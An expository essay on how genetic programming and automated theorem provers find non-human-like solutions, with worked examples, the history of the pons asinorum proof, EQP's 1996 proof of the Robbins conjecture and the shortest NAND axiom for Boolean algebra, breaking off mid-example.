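# Non-human-like solutions from genetic programming and automated theorem proving, and what they show about machine cognition

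## How genetic programming and theorem provers search, and what counts as a non-human-like answer

Genetic programming produces computer programs by trial and selection. A computer generates many candidate programs at random, scores each one on a task, and builds new candidates from those that scored well. In automated theorem proving, a computer searches for formal proofs of mathematical statements using fixed rules of inference. The two fields have separate histories, but in both, a person defines what counts as success and a computer then searches for a solution without human guidance.

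Such searches have sometimes surprised the people who ran them. In 1996 a theorem prover settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, and evolved circuits have worked by exploiting physical effects that no engineer had meant to use. Calling a result like these "non-human-like" can mean that the answer is unlike what people produce, that the search is unlike human thinking, whatever the answer looks like, or that people can confirm the answer works but still cannot explain it. A result may be non-human-like in one of these senses and ordinary in the others. Telling which senses apply requires knowing how the searches run.

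### Genetic programming

Suppose someone wants a formula that fits five data points: when x is −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, y is 3, 1, 1, 3 and 7. The person supplies the operations +, − and × and the symbols x and 1, and the computer combines them at random into formulas.

Genetic programming stores each formula as a tree. The tree for x + 1 has the plus sign at the top, with x and 1 on the two branches below it. In (x + 1)·x, the top node is a multiplication sign, and the whole tree for x + 1 is its left branch. Every branch is itself a complete formula, so the computer can replace any branch with another and always get a formula it can evaluate. Cutting ordinary program text at random places would nearly always produce gibberish.

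Next comes the fitness function, the score that decides which candidates survive. For this problem a natural choice is the total error: at each of the five points, take the distance between the formula's value and the wanted value, then add the five distances. Low is good and zero is perfect. The score is also the only statement of the goal that the search ever receives. Here is a starting population of four:

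| Candidate | Values at x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| x·x | 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 | 7 |
| 1 + 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 9 |
| x + 1 | −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 10 |
| x − 1 | −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 | 20 |

None of the candidates is good, but selection only requires that some be better than others. A common way to select parents is the tournament, which draws two candidates at random and keeps the better one. Suppose x·x beats 1 + 1, and x + 1 beats x − 1.

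The winners now undergo crossover, which swaps a random branch of one parent with a random branch of the other. If the computer swaps the 1 in x + 1 with the entire tree x·x, the children are x + x·x and plain 1. The second child fits poorly, with an error of 10. The first has the values 2, 0, 0, 2 and 6, so it misses every point by exactly 1, and its total error of 5 beats both parents. Mutation, the other source of novelty, replaces a random branch with a newly generated one. Applied to a copy of x·x, it might turn the second x into x − 1, giving x·(x − 1), whose error is 13. Most mutations increase the error in this way, but mutation is useful because it can introduce material that the population lacks.

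The second generation might then consist of x + x·x, the constant 1, the mutant x·(x − 1) and an unaltered copy of x + 1. In the next round of tournaments x + x·x beats the mutant, and x + 1 ties with the constant and goes through on a coin toss. Crossover swaps the lone x in x + x·x with the whole of x + 1. The child is (x + 1) + x·x, its error is zero, and the search stops. (The luck here is generous. Real runs typically keep hundreds or thousands of candidates and go on for dozens of generations.)

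A person who remembers school algebra would notice that the target values 3, 1, 1, 3, 7 change by −2, 0, 2 and 4, and that these changes rise by 2 each time, which indicates a quadratic. They could then quickly work out x² + x + 1, the same formula that the search evolved. The search was unlike human thinking but its answer was ordinary, so a non-human-like search does not guarantee a non-human-like answer. The search could just as well have stopped at (x + 1)·(x + 1) − x, which few people would write down, because it also has an error of zero and the score gives no advantage to the tidier formula.

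Genetic programming is a special case of the genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate answers, scores them, and makes new ones by copying, mixing and random change. John Holland, at the University of Michigan, developed genetic algorithms in the 1960s and 1970s, and John Koza, at Stanford, made the version with trees widely known around 1990. In the older form, each candidate is usually a fixed-length string of bits. For the same five points, a designer might decide in advance that the formula will be ax² + bx + c, with each coefficient a whole number from 0 to 7 written in three bits. The string 001 000 011 then stands for x² + 3, and 011 001 001 for 3x² + x + 1. Crossover cuts both strings at the same place and swaps the tails. A cut after the third bit gives 001 001 001, or x² + x + 1.

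Scoring and selection work as before, but the designer settles less in advance. There are only 512 strings of nine bits, each encoding a quadratic or something simpler, whereas a tree can grow into a formula whose shape nobody had in mind. Bit strings can also produce unexpected results, since the bits can encode the wiring of a chip. Some of the best-known surprises in evolved hardware came from bit strings, though popular accounts often describe them as genetic programming.

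### Automated theorem provers

A classic theorem prover works by contradiction. It adds the negation of the statement to be proved to the axioms, then derives consequences until two of them contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, the contradiction must come from the negation, so the statement follows from the axioms.

In one small algebra problem, an operation, written with a dot, has an element e that changes nothing (e·x = x and x·e = x). Grouping does not matter ((x·y)·z = x·(y·z)), and any element combined with itself gives e (x·x = e). Instructions for flipping light switches behave this way, since flipping the same switches twice leaves the room as it was. The claim to prove is that order never matters, so x·y = y·x for every x and y. The prover adds the denial of this claim, that a·b ≠ b·a for two particular elements a and b.

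To combine equations the prover relies on unification, a procedure that J. A. Robinson built into automated proof in 1965. Unification takes two expressions and looks for values of their variables that make them identical. Consider u·u, the left side of the cancelling rule with its variable renamed, and (x·y)·z, the left side of the grouping rule. They become identical if both u and z stand for x·y, since each then reads (x·y)·(x·y). By contrast, u·u and a·b do not unify, because u cannot be a and b at once. When unification succeeds, two equations apply to one and the same expression and rewrite it in two different ways. The two results must be equal, and that is a new equation. For this problem, four such steps and a substitution are enough:

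1. Take (x·x)·z. The cancelling rule turns it into e·z, which is z. The grouping rule turns it into x·(x·z). So x·(x·z) = z.
2. Take (x·y)·(x·y). The cancelling rule makes it e, and the grouping rule makes it x·(y·(x·y)). So x·(y·(x·y)) = e.
3. Take x·(x·(y·(x·y))). By step 1 the whole expression is y·(x·y). By step 2 everything after the first x is e, which leaves x·e, or x. So y·(x·y) = x.
4. Take y·(y·(x·y)). By step 1 it is x·y. By step 3 the part in the outer brackets is x, which leaves y·x. So x·y = y·x.
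5. Use this to rewrite the left side of the denial, a·b ≠ b·a. It becomes b·a ≠ b·a, which is absurd.

The intermediate equations are lemmas, statements proved on the way to the final one. An algebra student would probably skip all of them and argue that if x·x = e, every element is its own inverse. The inverse of a product is the product of the inverses in reverse order, so a·b = b·a. This argument uses the concept of an inverse, while the derivation above regroups terms until some of them cancel.

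Written out like this, the derivation also looks far more purposeful than it is. At each point the prover has many pairs of equations to try, and most of the results lead nowhere. It keeps one collection of equations it has processed and another of equations still waiting. It takes an equation from the waiting list, combines it with everything in the processed collection, simplifies the results, discards duplicates and special cases of what it already has, adds the rest to the waiting list, and repeats. The choice of which equation to take next largely determines whether a run succeeds. A standard policy is to take the shortest equation most of the time and the oldest every so often, so that none waits forever.

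This procedure, called saturation, derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction or nothing new follows. If nothing new follows and the rules are complete (strong enough to reach every contradiction that exists), the statement does not follow from the axioms. The run may also never end. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, point out that for many systems of axioms no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. If a prover has run for a week without a result, there is no general way to tell whether it will ever finish.

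Dean and Naibo classify such provers as brute-force search, a refinement of generating candidates and testing them. That seems right as far as it goes, though they also list the exact meaning of "brute force" among the questions philosophers have neglected. On any problem of interest, a prover that picked its equations blindly would generate too many consequences to handle. The people who build provers put much of their ingenuity into how to choose equations and what to discard.

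### SAT solvers and proof assistants

A SAT solver handles a narrower kind of question, namely whether true/false values can be chosen to satisfy every logical constraint in a list. Suppose the constraints are "p or q", "not p or q", "p or not q" and "not p or not q". The solver first tries making p true. The second constraint then forces q to be true, but the fourth forbids it. So p must be false, but then the first constraint forces q to be true and the third forbids it. No choice works, and the record of failures proves this. Modern solvers do the same with millions of constraints. After each dead end, they add a constraint that rules out the combination of values that caused it. Mathematicians can use a SAT solver whenever they can translate a question into a finite list of constraints.

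Proof assistants such as Lean check proofs that a person or program has written in a formal language, testing every step against a small, fixed set of rules. Dean and Naibo mention the best-known older example, the formal verification of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. A proof assistant doesn't assess elegance or motive, so it would accept both the five-step derivation above and the student's argument about inverses.

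### The triangle and its mirror image

The oldest popular example of a machine thinking unlike a person concerns the school geometry theorem that if two sides of a triangle are equal, so are the angles at its base. It is Proposition 5 in Book I of Euclid's *Elements*, and generations of pupils knew it as the *pons asinorum*, or bridge of asses.

In a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC, the usual schoolbook proof that the angles at B and C are equal starts with a line from A that halves the angle there and meets the base at X. Triangles ABX and ACX then match in two sides and the angle between them. By the side-angle-side rule, which Euclid proves just before this theorem, they are congruent, meaning equal in all respects, so the angles at B and C are equal. In his own proof, which the Clay Mathematics Institute publishes in Greek and English, Euclid extends the two equal sides below the base,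 marks off equal lengths on the extensions, and joins the new points crosswise to B and C. He then uses two pairs of congruent triangles and a subtraction of angles. He avoided halving the angle because his method for doing so comes four propositions later and depends, through a chain of earlier results, on the theorem about base angles, so a textbook that halves the angle first risks arguing in a circle.

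The other proof adds no lines to the triangle. It compares triangle ABC with triangle ACB, which is the same triangle read in the opposite direction. AB in the first equals AC in the second, AC in the first equals AB in the second, and both triangles have the same angle at A. The two are congruent by side-angle-side, so the angle at B equals the angle at C.

In the popular version of the story, a computer invented this proof. *From Pappus to today* (Deakin, 1990) begins by quoting a 1966 book on mathematics in management, whose writer says a computer "produced a more elegant proof" and wonders why none of the millions of children who learned the usual proof had found it. According to the University of Illinois' *Greek Geometry*, scientists at MIT programmed a machine to discover theorems, and most of its results were dull until it "rediscovered" the mirror-image argument. According to ThatsMaths'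 *Pons Asinorum*, a summary of Deakin's findings, many people around 1960 took the proof to show that computers can be creative, and Douglas Hofstadter used it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, originally found the proof without a computer in 1956, around the time of the Dartmouth summer project that gave the field its name. According to ThatsMaths, he told an interviewer in 1981 that he had found it "by hand simulation of what a machine might do". He wrote down a few general techniques, such as showing that two angles are equal by finding them in congruent triangles, and followed them on paper. They led him to compare the triangle containing the angle at B with the triangle containing the angle at C. These were the same triangle under two names, and his rules did not exclude comparing a triangle with itself.

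The evidence for the moment itself is a twenty-five-year-old recollection, but papers from the period confirm that Minsky was working on the problem. The Computer History Museum holds a folder of his *Notes on the Geometry Problem, Parts I and II* (1956). His memo *Exploration Systems and Syntactic Processes*, in the Dartmouth papers, lays out a plan for a geometry machine but doesn't include the isosceles proof.

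A working program came three years later. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM had been impressed by Minsky's paper exercise and recruited a young physicist, Herbert Gelernter, to build it. Gelernter, Hansen and Loveland report in *Empirical explorations of the geometry theorem machine* (1960) that the program, which ran on an IBM 704 and had some 20,000 instructions, proved its first theorem in early spring 1959. According to the account from the 1981 interview, Gelernter then gave the program the isosceles theorem, and it too produced the mirror-image proof. If so, the popular version is partly true, because a computer did eventually find the proof, though it was not the first to do so.

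The proof was already about sixteen centuries old. Thomas Heath's commentary on Euclid, which Trinity College Dublin hosts in transcription, cites the ancient commentator Proclus, who credits the proof to Pappus of Alexandria. Pappus worked around 320 AD, and his version begins by treating the one triangle as two. People still knew the proof in later centuries, and some disliked it. Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, imagined Euclid responding, "Surely that has too much of the Irish Bull about it". An Irish bull is a remark that contradicts itself without the speaker noticing. ThatsMaths reports that at least one schoolchild lost marks for giving the proof in an examination. The Math Page, an online geometry course, now teaches it as the first proof of the theorem.

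The proof differs from the one in schoolbooks, but people had produced it long before computers, so at most it is unlike what most people produce. Even that weaker claim has some support. Clark University's *Proposition 5* rates Pappus's proof as much shorter than Euclid's but conceptually harder, because the reader has to treat one triangle as two, or match a triangle with itself in a way other than the obvious one. Minsky similarly explained that a person feels that giving one object two names is a kind of cheating, while his imaginary machine had too little knowledge of triangles to rule this out.

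The search also resembled human practice, since a man carried it out with a pencil, working backwards from the goal as pupils learn to do. The machine Minsky planned in the Dartmouth memo was to be even closer to it. It would draw a diagram and measure it to see whether two angles looked equal before attempting a proof, then redraw the figure with different proportions in case the match was an accident. He thought a good student does this mentally, almost without noticing. Saturation is very different, because it uses no diagram and mostly derives whatever can be derived.

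As for the third sense, the proof is easy to explain. It takes two lines, and a reader who follows them knows why the theorem is true. So the most famous early case of a machine's alien cleverness is a slightly unusual answer that was found by a fairly human search and is easy to understand. A stronger case would have to be less human-like in at least one of these senses, and somebody would have to check, as Deakin did here, whether a person had found the same answer first.

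### Task-oriented machines

The geometry program does resemble saturation provers and genetic programming in how people judged it. A task-oriented machine, here, is a system judged only by whether its output passes a stated test, not by how it produced that output. Around 1960, John McCarthy, Minsky and their colleagues at MIT took this approach in *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement of their research group's objectives. They wrote that they would program computers to deal directly with the abstractions a problem needs, and would not simulate "hypothetical physiological structures". Where nobody knew a method for solving a problem, they expected to search through possible solutions. In the same years, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon instead wanted programs that went through the steps that human subjects reported. A program that reached the right answer by the wrong route would have counted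 against their theory.

The definition depends on how a program is judged and allows any design. Gelernter's program consulted a diagram, as students do, but it is still task-oriented because it was judged on whether it produced a valid proof. Its makers took their problems from high-school textbooks and final examinations. They doubted that any but the brightest students could have solved the hardest ones, given the same concepts and earlier theorems as the program.

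Proof checkers and fitness functions differ in how fully they test for what their authors want. A proof that passes a correct checker is valid, however odd its origin, and the only remaining concern is whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. A fitness function usually tests only a sample of the goal. For example, adding x·(x − 1)·(x + 1)·(x − 2)·(x + 2) to x² + x + 1 makes no difference at the five data points from the example above, because the added product is zero at each of them. Both formulas have a total error of zero, so the search has no basis for preferring either, even though at x = 3 the short formula gives 13 and the long one gives 133.

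## The Robbins problem, solved by a prover in 1996

On 10 October 1996, a prover called EQP, written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, produced a proof for the Robbins problem, which people had tried to solve for about sixty years. This time the machine found a proof first, whereas people had found the mirror-image proof of the triangle theorem long before any machine did.

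The problem concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Here x + y means "x or y" and n(x) means "not x". There is no need for a separate "and", because "x and y" is the same as n(n(x) + n(y)). In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that all the laws of Boolean algebra follow from three equations:

- x + y = y + x (commutativity: order makes no difference)
- (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) (associativity: grouping makes no difference)
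- n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x (Huntington's equation)

Read as logic, Huntington's equation means that x is true exactly when "x and not y" is true or "x and y" is true. Shortly afterwards Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation could take its place:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Robbins's equation uses n four times, one fewer than Huntington's. Mathematicians call any system that obeys commutativity, associativity and Robbins's equation a Robbins algebra. It is easy to check that every Boolean algebra is a Robbins algebra. The open question was whether every Robbins algebra is Boolean, that is, whether Huntington's equation follows from those three axioms.

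According to *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996), Robbins and Huntington could not find a proof, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later studied the problem. Tarski put the problem in a book and handed it out to graduate students and visitors, according to the New York Times story on the solution, quoted in the mailing-list post *breakthrough in AI* (Burkhead, 1996).

Mathematicians may have failed to solve the problem partly because, as *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) points out, the only known Robbins algebras were also Boolean, which gave them little evidence on which to form an intuition. Any non-Boolean one would have had to be infinite. They were left to manipulate symbols without the usual shortcuts. They couldn't even use n(n(x)) = x, the rule that two negations cancel, because nobody knew whether it held in every Robbins algebra.

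### What Winker contributed

In 1979 Steve Winker, a student, heard about the problem from his adviser. Larry Wos, who worked on theorem proving at Argonne, suggested that Winker add an extra assumption to Robbins's equation and see whether the algebra then had to be Boolean. One easy example is the assumption that double negations cancel, so that n(n(x)) = x. Bramhe and Pathak (2020) write out the argument in *Automated Theorem Proving and the Robbins Conjecture*. Replacing x with n(x) in Robbins's equation gives n(n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y))) = n(x). Applying n to both sides and cancelling the double negations then gives Huntington's equation.

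Argonne's provers dealt with several assumptions like this one. Winker then showed that much weaker ones are enough. The algebra only needs to contain two elements C and D with C + D = C, or even just n(C + D) = n(C). In a Boolean algebra, any C works if D is zero, the element that stands for "false". Nobody knew whether every Robbins algebra had such a pair, but the task was now to find a single pair instead of proving a law about all elements.

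Winker proved these results by hand, using what he had learned from the provers' searches. *Studying Algebraic Structures using Prover9 and Mace4* (2019) describes his work as a mixture of human reasoning and automated search. Provers at Argonne National Laboratory later proved both results. The laboratory's *Robbins Algebra Lemmas* gives the running times as 1,902 seconds for C + D = C and 608,688 seconds, about a week, for n(C + D) = n(C). So a machine could do the proving in Winker's part of the work, but people had the idea of looking for sufficient conditions and chose which ones to try.

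### How EQP searched

EQP used saturation, starting from Robbins's equation and the denial of Winker's weakest condition, n(x + y) ≠ n(x) for every x and y.

Commutativity and associativity were not on the list of equations because McCune had built them into the program. A sum of four different terms can be written in 120 ways, counting every order and grouping. A prover that treats the two laws as ordinary equations spends much of its time turning one version into another. EQP treated all 120 as the same expression, and its unification procedure matched terms regardless of order or grouping. Hurd, in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, gives the example of f(x) + c + h(x) and h(c) + c + f(y). The two sums do not unify when compared from left to right, but they have the same three terms if x and y both stand for c.

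The drawback is that two expressions can now match in many ways. Ordinary unification gives at most one most general match. When order and grouping are ignored, x + x + x and y + z + u + v have 1,044,569 such matches. McCune therefore restricted which matches the program considers, leaving 139 for this pair. The restriction makes EQP incomplete, so in theory it can miss a contradiction, though Hurd notes that nobody had seen this happen in practice.

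McCune also set EQP to discard any equation with a weight above 70, where weight is roughly the number of symbols. Another setting stopped it from rewriting inside an expression that a substitution had just brought in, because it could have done that rewriting earlier. The successful search ran for about 8 days on an IBM RS/6000 and used about 30 megabytes of memory. Dean and Naibo report that 2,612,977 rewriting attempts yielded 49,548 equations. The job was running in the background, and Beeson reports in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that nobody noticed it had finished until a day later.

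Nobody guided EQP during the run, but McCune ran the program many times, watching the output and adjusting the settings between runs. *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski 1997) reproduces a statement in which he wrote that it was "not a simple matter of giving the conjecture and pushing a button". Dean and Naibo mention several weeks of failed runs. The settings controlled things like how long an equation could be and how the program weighed short equations against old ones, and they were not specific to Boolean algebra. People who work on a problem for weeks usually come to understand it better, but McCune seems to have gained a better understanding of the search.

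EQP could not output its proof in enough detail for a machine to check, so McCune used the proof's steps to guide Otter, an older Argonne prover, to a fully detailed proof of the same theorem. A separate program, simple enough for people to inspect, then checked every step.

### Reading the proof

The proof that came out of all this is short. Dean and Naibo count 13 lines, Beeson fifteen, and *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* seventeen steps. The individual lines are another matter. This one, with its letters renamed, comes from EQP's proof that every Robbins algebra has a pair with C + D = C:

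n(n(n(n(n(n(p) + q) + p + q + q) + n(n(p) + q) + n(q + r) + r) + r + s) + n(n(q + r) + s)) = s

The line above uses n eleven times, nested up to six deep, but it is one step from Robbins's equation, which can be written n(n(v + s) + n(n(v) + s)) = s. EQP had already found a long expression v for which n(v) = n(q + r), and substituting that expression for v gives the line.

Until the proof is finished, nobody can infer v = q + r from n(v) = n(q + r), because that inference cancels a double negation. A reader who knows Boolean algebra will want to simplify v this way, but has to carry the whole expression along and treat it as meaningless.

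The end of the proof is much easier to follow, at least with some abbreviations. Write 2x for x + x, 3x for x + x + x and so on, and write a for n(n(3x) + x). Late in the proof EQP has the two equations n(a + 5x) = n(3x) and n(a + n(3x)) = x. It finishes by using Robbins's equation twice, in the form n(n(n(v) + u) + n(v + u)) = u:

1. Let v be 3x and u be a + 2x. This gives n(n(n(3x) + a + 2x) + n(a + 5x)) = a + 2x. Since n(a + 5x) = n(3x), it becomes n(n(n(3x) + a + 2x) + n(3x)) = a + 2x.
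2. Let v be a + n(3x) and u be 2x. Since n(v) = x, this gives n(n(3x) + n(a + n(3x) + 2x)) = 2x.
3. Apart from the order of terms, the left sides are now the same. So a + 2x = 2x.

This is C + D = C, with 2x as C and a as D, and Winker's result does the rest.

These lines have a meaning of sorts. In a Boolean algebra 3x is the same as x, so n(3x) + x means "not x or x", which is always true, and a is its negation, which is always false. EQP had constructed something that should be zero and shown that adding it to 2x changes nothing, which a person could have planned to do.

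It is harder to see why a person would have chosen three copies of x. In this derivation the number comes from matching symbols. Earlier equations fit the long line above only if its p matches q + r and its p + q matches 2r, which makes r twice q and p three times q. This reason concerns the shapes of expressions and has no evident connection with logic.

Mohan Ganesalingam and Timothy Gowers use the proof as an example of this in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013). They describe it as a combinatorial object, a sequence of statements that obeys certain rules and ends with the statement to be proved. They argue that most proofs mathematicians find come with some kind of story about the ideas behind them. The would-be zero provides a little of that story for this proof, but only after the fact, and it doesn't explain the long line.

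### Attempts to make the proof human

McCune simplified the proof for his 1997 journal paper. According to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*, he reduced it to eight steps, and Dahn reworked it by hand in 1998 to make it more readable. The journal version proves C + D = C directly, without the lemma about n(C + D) = n(C), according to the page for McCune's *Solution of the Robbins Problem*. The same page lists a direct proof of Huntington's equation from the same search.

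That bears on how much of the result is due to people. Dean and Naibo stress that EQP did not prove the original statement, and that what it did prove mattered only because of a lemma proved by a human. This was true in October 1996, but the direct proof shows that the theorem does not need the lemma, and that the program could reach Huntington's equation once McCune had found settings that worked. Winker's conditions gave the first successful search a closer goal. We don't know whether McCune would have kept trying without them.

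Veroff (2002), in *Robbins Algebra*, also published a single Otter derivation of Huntington's equation. He wrote that, as far as he knew, all earlier presentations were sequences of proofs. A single derivation is logically tidier but probably harder to read, because lemmas give readers places to stop and review the argument.

Other people added structure to the proof. *A Complete Proof of the Robbins Conjecture* (Wampler-Doty, 2026) formalizes a 2003 version by A. Mann in the proof assistant Isabelle. Its six "movements" establish the pair with C + D = C, find an element that is unchanged when added to itself, build a zero from it, and then prove that x + x = x, that double negations cancel, and finally that Huntington's equation holds. Each movement ends with a law that a student of Boolean algebra would recognise. The intermediate elements have names, and sums such as x + x + x have abbreviations.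 The opening calculation is still essentially EQP's and contains the same expression, n(n(3x) + x).

People disagree about how hard the original proof was to check. Beeson thought people could check it easily, and says this is why nobody argued about whether to accept it, whereas people had argued about the 1976 computer proof of the four-colour theorem. Brandon Fitelson, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found the substitutions so unintuitive that he thought it nearly impossible to verify the whole proof by hand. He reconstructed it step by step with the mathematics software Mathematica, and *Proof of Robbins' Conjecture* (Fitelson, 1997) made the notebook available. They can both be right, because checking a line takes a minute if someone says what to substitute for v and u, as in the three steps above. Finding the substitution from the line alone, when the terms may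 be in any order, can take much longer.

### Was the notation the obstacle?

Kauffman (2001) argued in *The Robbins problem* that people can fill in and understand the computer's proof, and that a suitable change of notation gives them access to an area of mathematics previously accessible only to computers.

It is possible to try this on the long line. Suppose that writing two things side by side means adding them, and that a pair of brackets means n. Robbins's equation turns into ((xy)(x(y))) = x, and the long line into

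((((((p)q)pqq)((p)q)(qr)r)rs)((qr)s)) = s

The new notation shortens the left side from 62 symbols to 37. There are no plus signs to regroup, and if the reader ignores the order of adjacent terms, commutativity and associativity need no separate steps. McCune did much the same for EQP when he built both into unification. This helps, but the brackets are still nested six deep and the line is no easier to understand. In the final steps, the big improvement came from naming n(n(3x) + x), which works just as well with the old symbols.

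Kauffman seems right that notation made EQP's proof hard to read, but there is little sign that it had stopped people from finding a proof. Naming an expression helps only someone who already knows which expression to name, and nobody knew that before October 1996. Kauffman himself had published a conference paper on Robbins algebras in 1990 without settling the problem. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*, all the proofs known by 2000 were based on EQP's. If notation had been the obstacle, one would expect somebody with the better notation to have found an independent proof, at least once they knew that the conjecture was true.

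### Would it have been creative in a human?

The New York Times reported the result on its front page on 10 December 1996. In the passage Beeson quotes, the newspaper said the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". Robbins, then 81, told the paper he was glad he had lived long enough to see it.

Burkhead objected on the same day that the program had been given the conjecture and had not thought of it. The same is true of every mathematician who proves somebody else's conjecture, and they still get credit for creativity. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, groups EQP with other brute-force programs that proposed no new ideas and only computed faster than people, who could in principle do the same given enough time. At one rewriting attempt a minute, day and night, a person would need about five years to make EQP's 2.6 million attempts.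 So Liu is right that a person could do it, but that person would be copying EQP's procedure, and this wouldn't settle whether the result was creative.

The way EQP chose its steps matters more. When a mathematician writes down an odd expression like n(n(3x) + x) and it turns out to be the key, people call it creative because they assume the mathematician had an insight. That is a natural assumption, since nobody finds such an expression by working through millions of alternatives by hand. EQP did work through the alternatives, in an order that depended on the length and age of equations. The newspaper was probably right about what people would have said of a human author, but they would have been inferring insight from the result, and that inference fails for EQP.

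The proof was still a considerable achievement. Beeson recalls that some people questioned whether anyone had really tried their hardest to solve the problem, but the discussion generally ended when the critics couldn't find a proof either. McCune was modest about his program. Hurd quotes him comparing a computer to a colleague who is "sometimes helpful, but often not".

Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* rejects the newspaper's statement that earlier conjectures proved by computer had been easy, and says that many of those proofs were quite difficult. It adds that the theorem had no known practical applications and only a few theoretical ones, which concerned the size of axiom systems. Provers soon helped to reduce the axioms of Boolean algebra to a single short equation.

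## The shortest axiom for Boolean algebra and its computer proof

In January 2000 Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created Mathematica, found a single equation from which all of Boolean algebra follows:

((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c

The dot stands for NAND, or "not both", so a·b is false when a and b are both true, and true otherwise. NAND alone can express the other operations: "not x" is x·x, "x and y" is (x·y)·(x·y), and "x or y" is (x·x)·(y·y).

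In 1913, Henry Sheffer published three NAND equations for Boolean algebra, which use the operation 17 times in total by Wolfram's count in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). Carew Meredith, an Irish mathematics coach, worked on shorter systems for nearly twenty years, and by 1967 he had two equations with a total of 9 NANDs. The single equation now called the Wolfram axiom has 6 NANDs.

Anyone can check that the equation is true of NAND. With 1 for true and 0 for false, there are eight cases:

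| a | b | c | (a·b)·c | a·((a·c)·a) | NAND of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column matches the column for c, so the equation is true of NAND. Showing this is the easy half of the proof. A single axiom must also exclude every operation that breaks any law of NAND, including operations on more than two values. The commutative law x·y = y·x is true of NAND, but it cannot serve as a single axiom because it is also true of "and". The equation ((p·p)·q)·(q·p) = q excludes every operation on two values except NAND and its close relative NOR ("neither"), but an operation on three values satisfies it and breaks other laws of NAND.

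### Finding the law

Wolfram's *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding* (2018) describes how his program listed equations from the shortest upwards and tested whether any unwanted operation satisfied them. By five in the morning on 29 January, he had ruled out every equation with four NANDs or fewer. He ruled out the last fourteen with five NANDs that evening. His tests left 25 of the 288,684 equations with six NANDs.

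Such tests can only eliminate candidates. To show that a candidate works, somebody has to derive a known set of axioms from it. Wolfram used Waldmeister, a prover by Arnim Buch and Thomas Hillenbrand, and it succeeded for the axiom above and for a sister law:

(a·((c·a)·a))·(c·(b·a)) = c

In February Wolfram also sent his candidates to McCune and Veroff's group, which used Otter. The group published a proof for the sister law in June 2000, and Wolfram published his own proof in his 2002 book. Some people were later unsure whom to credit. In *Boolean Algebra/Simplicity*, Szudzik (2018) retracted an earlier statement that Veroff, not Wolfram, had proved the axiom.

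Wolfram was wrong to write in 2018 that only two of the 25 candidates had survived. He was more careful in the book's notes, Wolfram Science's *Searching for logic [axioms]*, where he wrote only that he had never managed to derive commutativity from the other 23. Hillenbrand reported in August 2003 that Waldmeister had proved two more, according to the web page that accompanies the Otter group's paper, *Short Single Axioms for Boolean Algebra* (McCune, Veroff and colleagues, 2000). Veroff later posted proofs of both from another prover in *Simple Axiom Systems for Boolean Algebra*. The Wolfram axiom is therefore one of at least four shortest axioms, not counting mirror images.

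No axiom with fewer than six NANDs can work, for a fairly simple reason. McCune, Veroff and colleagues (2002), in *Short Single Axioms for Boolean Algebra*, had programs list every shorter true equation and discard those that fail for obvious reasons. Apart from mirror images, the rest were all special cases of eight equations of the form (y·x)·(x·T) = x, each with a different expression for T. A model-searching program then found an operation on four elements that satisfies all eight but, unlike NAND, is not commutative.

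The operation came as a table of sixteen numbers, but it can be described simply. Each element is a pair of bits, and x·y is the second bit of y followed by the first bit of x. Then y·x begins with the second bit of x, and x·T ends with the first bit of x, whatever T is. The product (y·x)·(x·T) puts these two bits back in order, which gives x. So all eight equations hold, yet x·y and y·x differ whenever x and y do. Therefore none of the eight implies commutativity, and none can be a single axiom for Boolean algebra.

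A machine found that table, and a person can see why it works, but nobody has reached the same understanding of the proof that the Wolfram axiom is sufficient for Boolean algebra.

### Inside the proof

Wolfram analyzed the proof that his software now produces in *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (2025), written for the theorem's twenty-fifth anniversary. The proof derives Sheffer's three axioms in 307 steps and fills about 30 pages. Its longest lemma has about 60 symbols, whereas the axiom has 15. The number of steps can vary between versions of the software. In 2018 the same function took 504 steps to derive Sheffer's third axiom alone, and the program has presumably changed since.

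Much of the difficulty is in proving that a·b = b·a. McCune and colleagues report that commutativity together with any one of the 25 candidates gives all of Boolean algebra. Wolfram's software proves commutativity in 104 steps, and he concentrated on those steps.

Each step makes a new lemma from two existing ones. In ordinary substitution, one equation rewrites part of another that already has the right form. Both examples here come from the published proof for the sister law. Suppose the prover has these two equations:

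(p·q)·(p·p) = p

(x·((y·z)·x))·(y·y) = (y·z)·(y·y)

The right side of the second equation is the left side of the first, with y for p and z for q. The prover replaces that right side with y and gets (x·((y·z)·x))·(y·y) = y.

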